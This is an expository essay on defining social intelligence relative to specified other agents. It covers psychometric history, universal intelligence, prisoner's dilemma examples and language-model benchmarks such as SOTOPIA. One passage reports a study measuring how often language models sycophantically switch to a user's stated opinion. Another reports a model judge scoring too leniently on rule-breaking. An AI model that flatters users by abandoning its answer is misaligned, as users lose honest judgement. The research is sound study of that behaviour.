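# Social intelligence as a relative property: defining and measuring it against specified other agents

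## Where the definition comes from and the terms it uses

Social intelligence is the ability to do well among others. Psychologists have used the term since 1920, at first only for people, and researchers now apply it to animals and computer programs too. Under one definition, an agent is socially intelligent to the degree that it succeeds in situations that contain other agents. The same agent can then be socially intelligent with some agents and inept with others. A negotiator who gets good terms from colleagues at home may get poor ones in a country where people don't pick up on the same hints. A program that plays a card game well with copies of itself may do badly with a human partner who follows other conventions. Both still have the same skills, but their results depend on the other agents involved, so the definition should specify those agents.

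### The terms, in a game of football

Five-a-side football illustrates every term the definition needs. An *agent* is anything that observes, acts and receives rewards, whether a person, an animal or a program. In football, the agents are the ten players. Each sees part of the pitch (an *observation*) and runs or kicks (an *action*). The *reward* is a number that measures how well an agent is doing at its goal, say 1 when the player's side scores, −1 when it concedes, and 0 otherwise.

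The *environment* is the rules of the situation, which determine what each participant can observe and do and how rewards are distributed. In football, it includes the pitch, the ball, the laws of the game and the scoring, but not the players. In everyday use, a person's environment also includes the people around them. The narrower definition lets a tester change the other participants while keeping the game the same.

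A *slot* is a place in the environment that one agent fills, such as goalkeeper. Five-a-side football has ten slots. A *team* is a set of slots that always receive the same reward. This usage comes from *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), which the two Valencia computer scientists first released in 2014. Their example is RoboCup Soccer, a football competition for robots, in which slots 1 to 5 form one team and slots 6 to 10 the other. Noughts and crosses has two teams of one slot each. Because teams are part of the rules, no agent can leave one during play. Agents can, however, make and break alliances during play, and the members of an alliance may gain unequally.

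A *line-up* is an assignment of agents to all the slots. The same agent may appear in it twice, as when a program plays noughts and crosses against a copy of itself. The *evaluated agent* is the one whose social intelligence the tester wants to measure, and the *other agents* fill the remaining slots. The tester draws the other agents from a *population*, which is a set of agents that each have a *weight* for how much they count towards the score.

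Suppose the evaluated agent is a striker. The striker's side wins by an average of two goals a match when the other four players pass quickly, but loses by an average of one when they never pass. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the striker's ability in general. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues remark in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that in many sports, finding out how good a player is requires appropriate team-mates and opponents as well as competent judges.

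### Four older definitions

The psychologist Thorndike (1920), in *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article for the general readers of *Harper's*, divided intelligence into mechanical intelligence for dealing with things, abstract intelligence for dealing with ideas and symbols, and social intelligence for dealing with people. He described social intelligence as the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", and so to act wisely in dealing with them. He wrote that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence.

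Most later definitions were similar. Weis and Süß (2005) trace several in *Social Intelligence*, a review of attempts to measure it. Moss and Hunt defined social intelligence in 1927 as "the ability to get along with others". Vernon's 1933 definition was longer and included knowledge of social matters, insight into the moods and personalities of strangers, and ease in society. Weis and Süß point out that only Thorndike and Vernon included both understanding people and behaving well among them; the rest chose one or the other. David Wechsler, who developed widely used intelligence tests, wrote in 1958 of "facility in dealing with human beings".

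Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo quote all four definitions and object that none is formal or practical enough to provide a clear way of measuring social intelligence. Each relies on terms that also need defining, such as "act wisely" or "get along". Two testers could both accept Thorndike's definition and still build tests with nothing in common.

The history of testing mostly supports the objection. Moss, Hunt and others based the George Washington Social Intelligence Test on the idea of getting along with others. In the items Weis and Süß list, the test-taker recognises faces from photographs, marks statements about human behaviour true or false, and chooses the best ending for a joke, but does not interact with anyone. Scores correlated as highly as 0.70 with verbal intelligence, and there was no evidence that they agreed with other measures of social intelligence. According to the Association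 for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story*, most serious specialists in mental measurement, including Wechsler, had dismissed the concept by 1960.

The objection is a little unfair to Thorndike, who saw the difficulty from the start. He considered showing children photographs and asking which lady looked worried, but doubted that pictures could safely replace real people. Thorndike wrote that social intelligence "requires human beings to respond to", and that standard laboratory conditions therefore don't capture it. The direct method would be to put a person among other people and see how that person does. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call this unusual in tests of humans. It is awkward in practice, and the tester must also decide who the other people are and what part they play.

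All four definitions assume that the others are human beings. Thorndike and Wechsler say so in their wording, and Moss and Hunt's "others" and Vernon's strangers are clearly people. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) makes the same observation about psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, as a whole. Thorndike also expected the ability to carry over from one group of people to another, so that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. He may well be right, but his guess is only about humans, and we can't infer from it how the politician would do among chimpanzees or trading programs.

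### Universal intelligence

The other source of the relative definition is artificial intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted one measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They reviewed experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

The definition's set-up has one agent and one environment, which exchange signals in turn. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The set-up uses rewards because a tester cannot explain a goal to a dog, or to most machines, but can reward the right behaviour and let the agent work out what earns the reward. In one example, a player watches two 50-cent coins being tossed, guesses before they settle whether there will be zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right.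 With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins a dollar in half the rounds, while either of the other guesses wins in a quarter of them. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

A single game shows little about general ability, so Legg and Hutter combine an agent's expected rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They measure an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

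The weights favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the facts. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although another formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider the preference for 10 part of intelligence, and they use the weights to reward it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score under this scheme because it plays superbly in one fairly complex environment and is useless in all the simple ones.

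*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. Performance can be summed over environments using any other weights. The Occam weighting is also hard to apply in practice, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that, for this reason, building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward.

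Legg and Hutter also wanted their measure to be absolute. They noted that an IQ score only places a person relative to a larger group, which would suit machines badly because the group would change with every advance in technology. An IQ score is relative in a different way from the striker's result in the football example. The other nine players' actions help to produce that result, while the comparison group in an IQ test has no effect on a person's answers.

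### From universal intelligence to a relative definition

Universal intelligence allows other agents as part of the environment, as a chess opponent is when chess counts as a single environment. But it gives environments with competent agents very little weight, because a program that generates one must also describe the agent, which takes many bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a thousand extra bits halve it a thousand times. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) put the probability that other agents or any social interaction will appear in an environment drawn at random with these weights at "almost 0" for many choices of the reference machine. The reference machine is the idealised computer on which one measures program length.

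The first working tests had the same gap. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test inspired by universal intelligence and meant for any kind of agent, and a prototype followed. The evaluated agent moves between connected cells, where the only other inhabitants, two figures named Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards. In the original design, randomly generated programs controlled these figures and were too crude to produce social behaviour. In the prototype, the figures repeated a fixed sequence of moves whatever the evaluated agent did.

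In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave this prototype to people and to simple programs that learn by trial and error. The people scored about the same as the programs. Since the people were surely more intelligent, the test had to be at fault. The researchers suspected that it gave too little weight to certain abilities, including social intelligence and the ability to build on knowledge acquired earlier.

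That second suspicion led to the experiments in *On Measuring Social Intelligence* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012). The researchers put several programs into the same cells at once, sometimes competing for rewards and sometimes pooling them all. The learning programs did far worse than they had alone. No people took part, so the experiments could not show why people had scored so poorly on the earlier test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would cope with other agents better than the programs had, and proposed comparing the two next.

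The experimenters also had to choose which other agents to include in the test, a choice earlier testers had been able to avoid. The difficulty of the test depends on how intelligent those agents are, which nobody has yet measured.

The 2014 paper starts from that problem and combines the two histories. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo widen Thorndike's definition so that both the evaluated agent and the agents it interacts with can be of any kind, natural or artificial. From universal intelligence they take the idea of measuring performance over a range of environments. They therefore define social intelligence as how well an agent performs across many environments "while interacting with other agents". They conclude that it is "a *relative* property", which cannot be given a value until somebody specifies the other agents and the environments. This follows from widening the definition.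 Thorndike's reference to men and women, boys and girls, at least vaguely indicated a population, but "any agent" does not, so the tester has to specify one.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo represent the other agents separately in the formula, whereas Legg and Hutter's scheme would have left them in the environment. They add that the tester must also specify roles, because a very able agent helps the evaluated agent if the two share rewards and hinders it if they compete for them. Only rewards count towards the score, so an agent gains nothing by being generous or outgoing unless that brings success.

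The 2014 definition of social intelligence is of a kind that Legg and Hutter had set out to avoid. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a range of them that varied with somebody's choice of a number, so they refused to leave open how to weigh early rewards against late ones. The 2014 paper calls its equations a skeleton, and each choice of population, environments, roles and weights gives a different quantity under the name of social intelligence.

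## Why the other agents have to be specified

A definition of social intelligence has to specify the other agents, because an agent can do well among some populations without being socially intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues object to letting any agents count, since the others might then be bacteria or sea sponges. An animal may thrive among them, but few people would call it socially intelligent for that. If the other agents are as unresponsive as stones, the situation isn't social at all.

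A tester could rule out dull agents, but capable ones also differ from each other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with lions, which are good at predicting how zebras will move but may be worse with other prey. They report no experiment to support this. If they are right, a lion's record against zebras is a poor guide to how it would do against other prey. The record also depends on the zebras, since a lion that catches more than its neighbour may be the better hunter or may live among zebras that are easier to outwit.

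In an environment with several slots, the reward in each slot can depend on what the agents in all of them do, as the striker's results did in five-a-side football. A score therefore describes how the evaluated agent performed with particular other agents, and a report that doesn't specify them omits something that helped to produce the score.

### A worked example: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

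In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each decide whether to blame the other for a crime. Refusing to blame the other counts as cooperating, and blaming counts as defecting. If both cooperate, both serve short sentences, and if both defect, both serve long ones. If only one defects, that suspect gets the shortest sentence of all and the other gets the longest. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo convert the four sentences into evenly spaced rewards:

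- 1 for defecting alone
- 1/3 each for mutual cooperation
- −1/3 each for mutual defection
- −1 for cooperating alone

The two players repeat the game for many rounds, and each sees what the other did in the round before.

Suppose the population contains three kinds of agent. Cooperators always cooperate, and defectors always defect. Reciprocators play *tit for tat*: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. Over a long game, the average rewards per round are as follows.

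| Evaluated agent | Against a cooperator | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Reciprocator | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Defector | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

When a defector meets a reciprocator, the defector gains 1 in the first round and the reciprocator loses 1. The reciprocator then defects too, and both get −1/3 in every later round. Their average payoffs therefore approach −1/3 as the game gets longer.

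Let *p* be the share of cooperators in the population, *q* the share of reciprocators and *r* the share of defectors, so that the three add up to 1. An evaluated agent's score is the average of its row in the table, weighted by these shares:

- Defector: *p* − (*q* + *r*)/3
- Reciprocator: (*p* + *q* − *r*)/3

The defector's score minus the reciprocator's is 2(*p* − *q*)/3, so the defector ranks higher exactly when cooperators outnumber reciprocators. The share of defectors doesn't affect this comparison, because both agents do equally badly against defectors.

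In a population of 60% cooperators, 20% reciprocators and 20% defectors, the defector scores 0.47 and the reciprocator 0.20. With 20% cooperators, 60% reciprocators and 20% defectors, the defector's score falls to −0.07 and the reciprocator's stays at 0.20. An unconditional cooperator would score 0.07 in both populations, so the defector drops from first of the three to last. The reciprocator rises from second to first only because the defector's score falls.

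In this game, no agent could earn the same score in every population, because even the worst player gets at least 1/3 a round against a cooperator and even the best gets at most −1/3 against a defector. This isn't true of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that a player who picks sides at random gets the same result on average against any opponent. That player's rank still depends on the population, because a rival who always shows heads will do better than break even against some opponents and worse against others.

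The population of opponents also determined the winner of a well-known contest between real programs. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen programs and one that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself. Axelrod used different rewards, under which constant mutual cooperation earned each player 600 points a game. Tit for tat won with an average of 504 points, and many commentators took it to be a good strategy in general.

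Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the results in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* They found that tit for tat tied for last place in the games among the eight "nice" programs, those that never defected first. The differences were small because nice programs cooperate with each other almost throughout. In the published scores, all eight were within about five points of each other out of nearly 4,800.

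Two other programs, which finished ninth and tenth, matter much more. Rapoport and colleagues use Axelrod's term "kingmakers" for them, because they largely determined the order of the nice programs. Tit for tat earned 597 points against each of them, while every other nice program did far worse against at least one. Removing the two kingmakers from the published table and recalculating the totals drops tit for tat from first place to eighth of the remaining thirteen.

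### When one agent ranks higher in every population

Some comparisons still hold when the population changes. In the table above, the reciprocator does as well as the cooperator against cooperators and reciprocators, and better against defectors. It therefore ranks at least as high as the cooperator in any mixture of the three.

An evaluated agent A ranks at least as high as another, B, in every population if and only if A does at least as well as B against every line-up of other agents. A score is a weighted average of an agent's rewards against different line-ups, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If A does at least as well against every line-up, its average is at least as high whatever the weights. But if B does better against even one line-up, a tester can give that line-up enough weight to put B ahead.

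One can also work out how much weight is enough. Suppose that B leads A by *d* against one line-up, and that A never leads B by more than *D* against any other. Any weight above *D*/(*d* + *D*) on the first line-up puts B ahead overall. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the defector leads the reciprocator by 2/3 against cooperators and trails by 2/3 against reciprocators. The defector therefore comes out ahead in any population of cooperators and reciprocators that is more than half cooperators.

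The condition assumes that the tester can weight whole line-ups. This is always possible in a two-player game, because the line-up contains only one other agent. In a larger game, a tester might fill each slot by a separate random draw from the population. The tester then can't give all the weight to a line-up containing two different agents, because the draws will sometimes produce two copies of the same one. As a result, A might stay ahead of B in every population despite doing worse with that line-up.

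Rankings depend on which agents the population can include, as well as on their shares. The prisoner's dilemma population could also include a touchy partner, which defects in the first round, then cooperates until the other player defects, and after that always defects. The unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating after the first defection and earns 1/3 in every later round. The reciprocator retaliates once, which sets off permanent defection, and its average falls to −1/3. With enough touchy partners in the population, the cooperator ranks above the reciprocator.

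The length of the game can also change the result. In a two-round game, the defector gains so much in the first round that it does at least as well as the reciprocator against each of the original three kinds of agent.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot spread once nearly everyone in a population uses it. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, concluded that no deterministic strategy has this property in this game. Even a strategy that dominates its population may not stay ahead when new kinds of agent arrive.

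### Is general intelligence any less relative?

A sceptic could reply that every ability is relative in this way. A runner's time depends on the distance, and a mark in arithmetic depends on the sums. If social tasks differ only by including other agents, it may seem pointless to single out social intelligence as a relative property.

The sceptic's claim also applies to universal intelligence. Nobody has to pick the tasks, but their weights depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching machines can completely reverse the ranking, even though it changes the length of the shortest program for an environment by at most a constant.

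Leike and Hutter mainly discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. By construction, AIXI earns the highest possible universal intelligence score on the reference machine it is built for. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to the lowest reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the highest reward for ever. They show that another reference machine can give this environment almost all the weight. If the environment gets 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

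They also proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that puts that behaviour's score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory".

Another of their theorems corresponds to the dominance condition. If one agent does better than another in some computable environment, it must do worse in some other. The proof uses a history after which the two agents choose different actions. Some computable environment produces that history for both agents, then gives the highest reward forever after one choice and the lowest forever after the other.

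The same construction works with a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If two agents, A and B, are deterministic and don't always behave alike, some sequence of moves by a partner will lead to a round in which one cooperates and the other defects. A partner can play that sequence, then cooperate forever if it sees A's move in that round and defect forever if it sees B's. From then on, A gets at least 1/3 a round and B at most −1/3. A partner that does the reverse puts B ahead. So if the population can include any partner, either of two such agents can score higher, depending on which partners it includes.

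Both constructions are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe an attempt to pick out natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that are easy to simulate on some agreed machine, but then somebody has to choose that machine. The sceptic is right that a measure of general intelligence also depends on a choice its users have to make.

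### What other agents add

One possible difference is that other agents respond to the agent under test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that in the repeated game, players can use their current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. In the worked example, the defector and the reciprocator both meet reciprocators, but the defector's partners soon defect while the reciprocator's partners cooperate. The tester therefore has to specify how the other agents would respond to whatever the evaluated agent does, because a description of how they behaved with someone else would be no use.

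Other agents respond to what the tested agent does, which makes them harder to specify than the walls of a maze. This doesn't set social intelligence apart from general intelligence, because Leike and Hutter's environments respond to the agent too. A tester could also treat a tit-for-tat player as part of the environment, as Legg and Hutter's scheme would.

A better reason for treating the social case as special is that a task's difficulty can depend on the other agents. When an agent works alone, a tester can roughly estimate the difficulty from the length of the task's description, without knowing anyone's ability. The estimate is rough because a long description may specify a world that gives high rewards whatever the agent does. In chess, the rules are always the same, but the difficulty of winning depends largely on the opponent.

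Finding out how intelligent an opponent is takes another test, which needs opponents of its own. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call this a "circular problem". Choosing opponents at random doesn't help much, because the tester can then compare two agents with each other but cannot place them on a general scale.

The scores from their experiments with several programs in the same cells show how much other agents can affect a program's performance. On their own, the three learning programs came close to an average reward of 0.5 after 10,000 steps. When they shared the cells with a fourth program that moved at random, none of them reached 0.02. Some of the fall was inevitable because four programs were sharing the rewards, but even a quarter of 0.5 is more than six times 0.02.

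Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the rest to how the programs learn. Each program keeps a table of the situations it can perceive, and every additional agent multiplies the number of situations. Without the random mover, and with ten times as many steps, two of the three programs got close to 0.2. Since the researchers changed both things at once, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the random mover.

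The researchers also estimated the complexity of each environment by compressing its description. Programs still tended to do better in simpler environments, but complexity was less closely related to difficulty than when each program worked alone.

These results support the claim that the other agents affect difficulty, but they complicate the idea that difficulty depends on how intelligent those agents are. The random mover has no intelligence, yet it seems to have been a serious obstacle for programs with this particular weakness. Tit for tat also complicates the idea, since it was the simplest of the fourteen programs that researchers submitted to Axelrod and it earned the most points. Even if a tester knew every opponent's intelligence, they couldn't work out from that alone how difficult the test would be for each evaluated agent.

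The circularity is also limited, because a tester can specify a population without measuring its ability. The worked example defined cooperators, reciprocators and defectors by their rules, and the scores could then be calculated. The problem arises when the tester wants to choose agents for their ability, or to claim that doing well among them takes a high degree of social intelligence. Some researchers have tried to avoid it recursively, by choosing each generation of opponents according to how well they did against the previous one.

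In theory, one could express the choice of a population as a choice of reference machine. Hernández Orallo and colleagues proposed weights that favour environments with capable agents in them, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some machine might produce roughly the same weights. The social case would then be an example of the dependence that Leike and Hutter found. But somebody would still have to decide which agents belong in the test, because, as Hernández Orallo and colleagues add, finding such a machine would be much like defining the social weights directly.

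The usual default works less well in the social case. Someone who has no particular tasks in mind can measure general intelligence by favouring short programs, as Legg and Hutter do. Whatever its faults, this produces many solitary problems, from very simple ones upwards. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the same rule to choose the other agents in the first generation of their scheme. Most of these agents are very simple, so a tester who relied on that rule alone would again be testing against something like the bacteria and sea sponges.

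## Deciding what counts as success: performance, sociability or social knowledge

After choosing the other agents, a tester still has to decide what to record when the evaluated agent meets them. Suppose a hotel manager wants to know which of two clerks is better with guests. The manager could measure their traits with a questionnaire about how outgoing, warm and patient they are. The manager could also test their social knowledge by having them judge what guests in photographs are feeling, because each photograph has a right answer. Or the manager could measure their performance by putting each clerk on the front desk for a month and counting the complaints that end with a satisfied guest.

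These methods may favour different clerks. A shy clerk who is poor at reading faces might still settle more complaints. Under the relative definition, that clerk has shown more social intelligence with those guests. But the manager should check how the clerk did it, since remembering which rooms are quiet would also help and has little to do with people.

### The case for counting only performance

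Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept that people associate social intelligence with being generous, open or extroverted, but they leave these traits out of their definition because they don't necessarily bring rewards. Such traits can still raise an agent's score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, willingness to cooperate increases an agent's rewards when its partner reciprocates, so the tester doesn't need to add points for it.

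They also want a test to follow from the definition of what it measures, and they complain that the usual tasks don't. Tests of social intelligence commonly include making eye contact or recognising oneself in a mirror, because decades of experiments had linked these tasks to social cognition. But defining social intelligence as "the ability to get along with others" doesn't imply that an animal must recognise its own reflection.

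Other animal experiments come closer to measuring performance. An experimenter may place food where animals can get it only by acting together, then count how much each obtains. Researchers also use such experiments to assess how selfish or altruistic the animals are. The same set-up can therefore measure performance or sociability, depending on what the experimenter records.

Performance tests are laborious to run. The tester needs suitable partners and time for them to interact, whereas a questionnaire takes a few minutes and one set of photographs can be used to test thousands of people. If traits or knowledge predicted performance closely, a tester could measure those instead.

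### How closely the measures agree in people

Breil, Mielke and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Actual Social Skill Expression from Personality and Skill Self-Concepts*, compared questionnaires with observed behaviour in 137 first-year medical students. The students answered one questionnaire about their personality and another about how well they could do things such as persuade people or manage stress. Each then did three five-minute role-plays with professional actors, who followed instructions on how to behave. Observers behind one-way mirrors rated how assertive the student was when trying to win over a distracted listener, how warm when supporting somebody in shock after a crisis, and how calm when giving a barely prepared talk to a cynic. Afterwards the students rated their own behaviour in each role-play.

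The correlations with the observers' ratings were as follows.

| Observed behaviour | Personality questionnaire | Skill questionnaire | Student's own rating of the role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Warm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Calm | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.24 |

Students who described themselves as outgoing or persuasive tended to come across as more assertive. The questionnaires had no statistically significant relationship with the warmth or calmness that observers saw. The true correlations may be higher, because a sample of this size could easily miss a weak relationship and, as Breil and colleagues point out, behaviour in one short situation is an unreliable guide to anyone's skill.

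But the observers rated the students' manner, not its effect on the actor. A student could get full marks for warmth without making the person in shock feel any better, so even these role-plays didn't quite measure performance under the relative definition.

Questionnaires about emotional intelligence, which concerns perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, have a similar weakness. Weis (2008), in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct*, cites a comparison by Pérez, Petrides and Furnham in which all 15 questionnaires correlated moderately to highly with personality inventories. They may therefore largely measure familiar personality traits. Breil and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people's ratings of their own emotional intelligence were unrelated to observers' ratings of their social competence.

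At the University of Magdeburg, Weis instead developed a test with right answers. Its main tasks introduce eight real people through their letters, recorded conversations, photographs and videos. After each scene, the test-taker judges on a seven-point scale what the person was thinking and feeling and how they related to the others present. The closer the judgement comes to the person's own answer, the higher the score. Other tasks test memory for social details and how quickly the test-taker notices social cues. Weis treats all of these as abilities, distinct from learned knowledge of social rules, but the tester scores them, too, by counting correct answers.

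She gave the test to 126 students and then, in a revised form, to 182 adults aged 23 to 40. Understanding the people in the scenes was almost uncorrelated with skill at ordinary reasoning problems (0.00 among the students and 0.14 among the adults). This was an advance on the George Washington test, which overlapped heavily with verbal intelligence. Social memory was less distinct, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.67 with ordinary memory.

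It is less clear what the understanding tasks do measure. They were only weakly related to personality traits. In the second study, Weis compared them with an older test of sensitivity to nonverbal cues and found correlations between −0.16 and zero, whereas agreement would have produced positive ones. The older test was itself unreliable, so this result isn't decisive. But it is consistent with *New Findings About Social Intelligence* (2013), a later paper on the Magdeburg test, which reports that tests of social intelligence generally agree poorly with one another.

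Researchers also have to choose how to decide which answers are correct. Weis treated the account of the person being judged as correct, although people can be mistaken about their feelings or reluctant to admit them. A common alternative is to score an answer by how many other test-takers gave it. When Weis scored the same tasks both ways, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.78, depending on whether the material was written, spoken or visual.

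None of the eight people in the Magdeburg test can respond to the test-taker. This is a considerable advantage, because everyone gets exactly the same task and no partner can lower anyone's score. But someone could read all eight people correctly and then say the wrong thing to them. Neither study measured how participants got on with other people, so the studies don't show how much understanding contributes to performance.

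### Language models that describe or predict well and act differently

Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, can fill in personality questionnaires and answer questions about other minds, so the same comparison is possible for them. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, along with tasks from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion attached. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's view.

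Only about 24% of the links between a model's self-reported trait and its behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, which is close to chance. Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed.

The largest models did somewhat better. For Qwen3 235B, the only model with a result clearly above chance, 82% of the links ran in the human direction. Newer models may well describe themselves more accurately. A tester would have to check this for each model before relying on its answers, and that requires running the behavioural test that the questionnaire was supposed to replace.

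Predicting other agents is a better candidate for a substitute, because an agent that knows what its partner will do has most of what it needs to respond well. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that one can't assume a language model that predicts its partner well will also respond well. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others think and what they will do. They call predicting another agent *literal* theory of mind and adapting to it *functional* theory of mind.

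To measure the functional kind, they use *regret*, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to its partner. If the agent earns *r*ₜ in round *t* and the best response would have earned *r*ₜ*, its regret over *T* rounds is

Σ (*r*ₜ* − *r*ₜ), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

Against a given partner, the agent with the lowest regret also has the highest total reward. Regret is therefore a performance measure, and like total reward it is relative to the partner, because the best response changes with the partner.

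The researchers had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best response wins every round, so a player choosing moves at random would have an average regret of about 1 per round. The researchers also asked the models to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated the regret each model would have had if it had acted on its predictions.

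| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played barely better than chance. Its chat version, further trained for conversation, predicted less accurately but earned more. Ranking the two by prediction accuracy would therefore have reversed their order on performance.

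These models date from 2023, and the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would play such an easy game. The distinction is still relevant, though. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this "knowing-doing gap" as a more serious criticism of theory-of-mind tests than the worry that models have seen the questions before, and *EnactToM* (2026) introduces a benchmark specifically for functional theory of mind. Prediction tests remain useful for finding out why an agent does badly. In LLaMA-2's case, the cause was evidently not a failure to notice what the opponent was doing.

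### SOTOPIA and its seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (2023), a widely used test of language models, scores several kinds of result from each conversation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had pairs of agents act out 90 social situations, such as haggling over an antique chair. Each agent gets a character and a private goal, for instance to buy the chair for $80 when the seller wants $90. The agents alternate for up to 20 turns, and can speak, gesture or act in each. A judge, either a person or GPT-4, then rates each agent on seven dimensions.

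| Dimension | What the judge rates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the agent achieved its goal | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge | Whether it gained new and important information | 0 to 10 |
| Secret | Whether it kept what it wanted to hide | −10 to 0 |
| Relationship | Whether its relationships got better or worse | −5 to 5 |
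| Social rules | Whether it kept to norms and laws | −10 to 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | What it gained or lost economically | −5 to 5 |

Zhou and colleagues included so many dimensions because people rarely pursue a single aim. Someone buying a chair from a neighbour usually also wants to stay on good terms with them. Scoring several aims is compatible with the relative definition, which lets the tester decide what earns rewards. Averaging the seven scores into an overall score creates a difficulty, because goal completion then makes up only a seventh of the total and a point for staying in character counts as much as a point for achieving the goal.

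An experiment with 20 of the hardest tasks shows the effect. People who played with GPT-4 scored 5.95 for goal completion, while GPT-4 scored 4.85 when it played with people, a statistically significant lead of 1.1 on a ten-point scale. Averaging all seven published scores gives 2.68 for the people and 2.59 for GPT-4, a lead of only 0.09 on a scale that is also ten points wide, from about −4.3 to 5.7. The people also lost 0.6 points for breaking social rules and GPT-4 lost none, although with so few conversations this could be chance.

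The goal scores show that the people got more of what they wanted than GPT-4 did, but a reader who saw only the overall scores would conclude that the two were about equally socially intelligent. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the seven scores separately. The later *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) keeps only goal completion and believability for its long series of conversations, in which the goal scores of models with a simple memory declined while people's stayed high.

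### When a model is the judge

Somebody has to judge how far each side achieved its goal in a conversation about a chair, whereas a football score is a matter of record. Human judges are slow and expensive, so most SOTOPIA scores come from a model. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters on 200 conversations. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion, 0.62 for financial benefits and 0.56 for relationships, but only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets. When people played the characters, the correlation was 0.78 for goal completion but fell to 0.34 for financial benefits.

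Part of the disagreement comes from the human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other. But GPT-4 also tended to be too lenient, most of all on social rules and secrets, the dimensions that penalise bad behaviour. On these it often gave higher marks than any of the human raters.

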